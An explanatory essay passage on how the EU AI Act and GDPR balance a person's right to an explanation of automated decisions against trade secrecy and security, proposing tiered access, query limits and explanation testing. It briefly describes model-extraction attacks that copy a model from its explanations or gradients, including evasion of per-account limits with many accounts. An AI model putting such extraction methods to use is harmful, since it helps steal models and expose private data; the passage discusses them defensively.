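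However, researchers have mostly measured attacks that use detailed explanations, such as gradients and full counterfactuals. Those results don't show how much someone trying to copy a model would gain from many short letters like Maria's. The gain is probably small for a large model, but a company with a simple scoring rule should measure it.

Secrecy can also harm the people affected by a decision. CK received information that contradicted the decision against her, and without a right to an explanation she would have had little chance of finding out why. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, campaigned for Article 86 and wants explanations under it to be detailed enough for an effective challenge.

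A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The article could still matter in cases like Maria's, where an employee makes the final decision. The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that these were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect.

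The judgment deals with trade secrets and other people's data but not with security. A bank that wanted to withhold a detail because it would help an attacker would probably have to show that the detail was also a trade secret, that disclosing it would harm other people's rights, or that a specific law allowed the bank to withhold it. A general claim that explanations are dangerous would probably not be enough.

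### Giving different people different explanations

These laws already provide a form of tiered access, in which the detail people receive depends on their role. Maria gets the reasons for the decision about her, the bank gets instructions from the provider, and national authorities can inspect the provider's technical documentation. If the bank claims secrecy, the data-protection authority or a court sees the disputed material. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so this is safer than giving the same material to every applicant.

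A company could apply the same principle internally. Developers might see gradients and full traces, while customer-service staff would see only the data, result and main reasons for one case. Fewer people could then leak the detailed explanations, but a dishonest developer could still take them.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks, and it requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. It doesn't specifically require providers to log reasoning traces. Providers that do log them should restrict access, because the traces may contain the personal data of people other than the user.

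The evidence for tiered access is mostly indirect. It comes from tests in which hiding reasoning traces would have prevented only some leaks of private records. Tiered access also can't protect an open-weight model.

### Limiting requests and testing explanations

Query limits can slow down someone copying a model, but they have to reflect how much each reply reveals. In Milli and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a limit of 100 queries would have held back a person who saw only predictions, but a person who saw gradients needed only 10. A service that returns detailed explanations should set a separate, lower limit for them.

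The law leaves some room to limit requests. The GDPR's introductory text describes a right to request data "at reasonable intervals", and a company can charge a reasonable fee for extra copies. But a bank can't refuse to explain its decision about Maria on the grounds that it has already explained a thousand others. Limits on each account also do little against someone with thousands of accounts, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop the copying of Claude.

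Security tests have the best supporting evidence. Before releasing an explanation, a company can measure the explanation gain for the strongest known copying or privacy attack, as researchers have done with classifiers. It should also test whether small changes to an input can change the explanation without changing the decision. For an explanation like Maria's, it should check that the stated reason affects the result.

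Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't explicitly require any of these tests. The Omnibus also links it to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. According to A&O Shearman, a system that complies with that law is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. If the checks under that law don't cover explanations, a company's system could be presumed to meet those requirements without the company testing its explanations.
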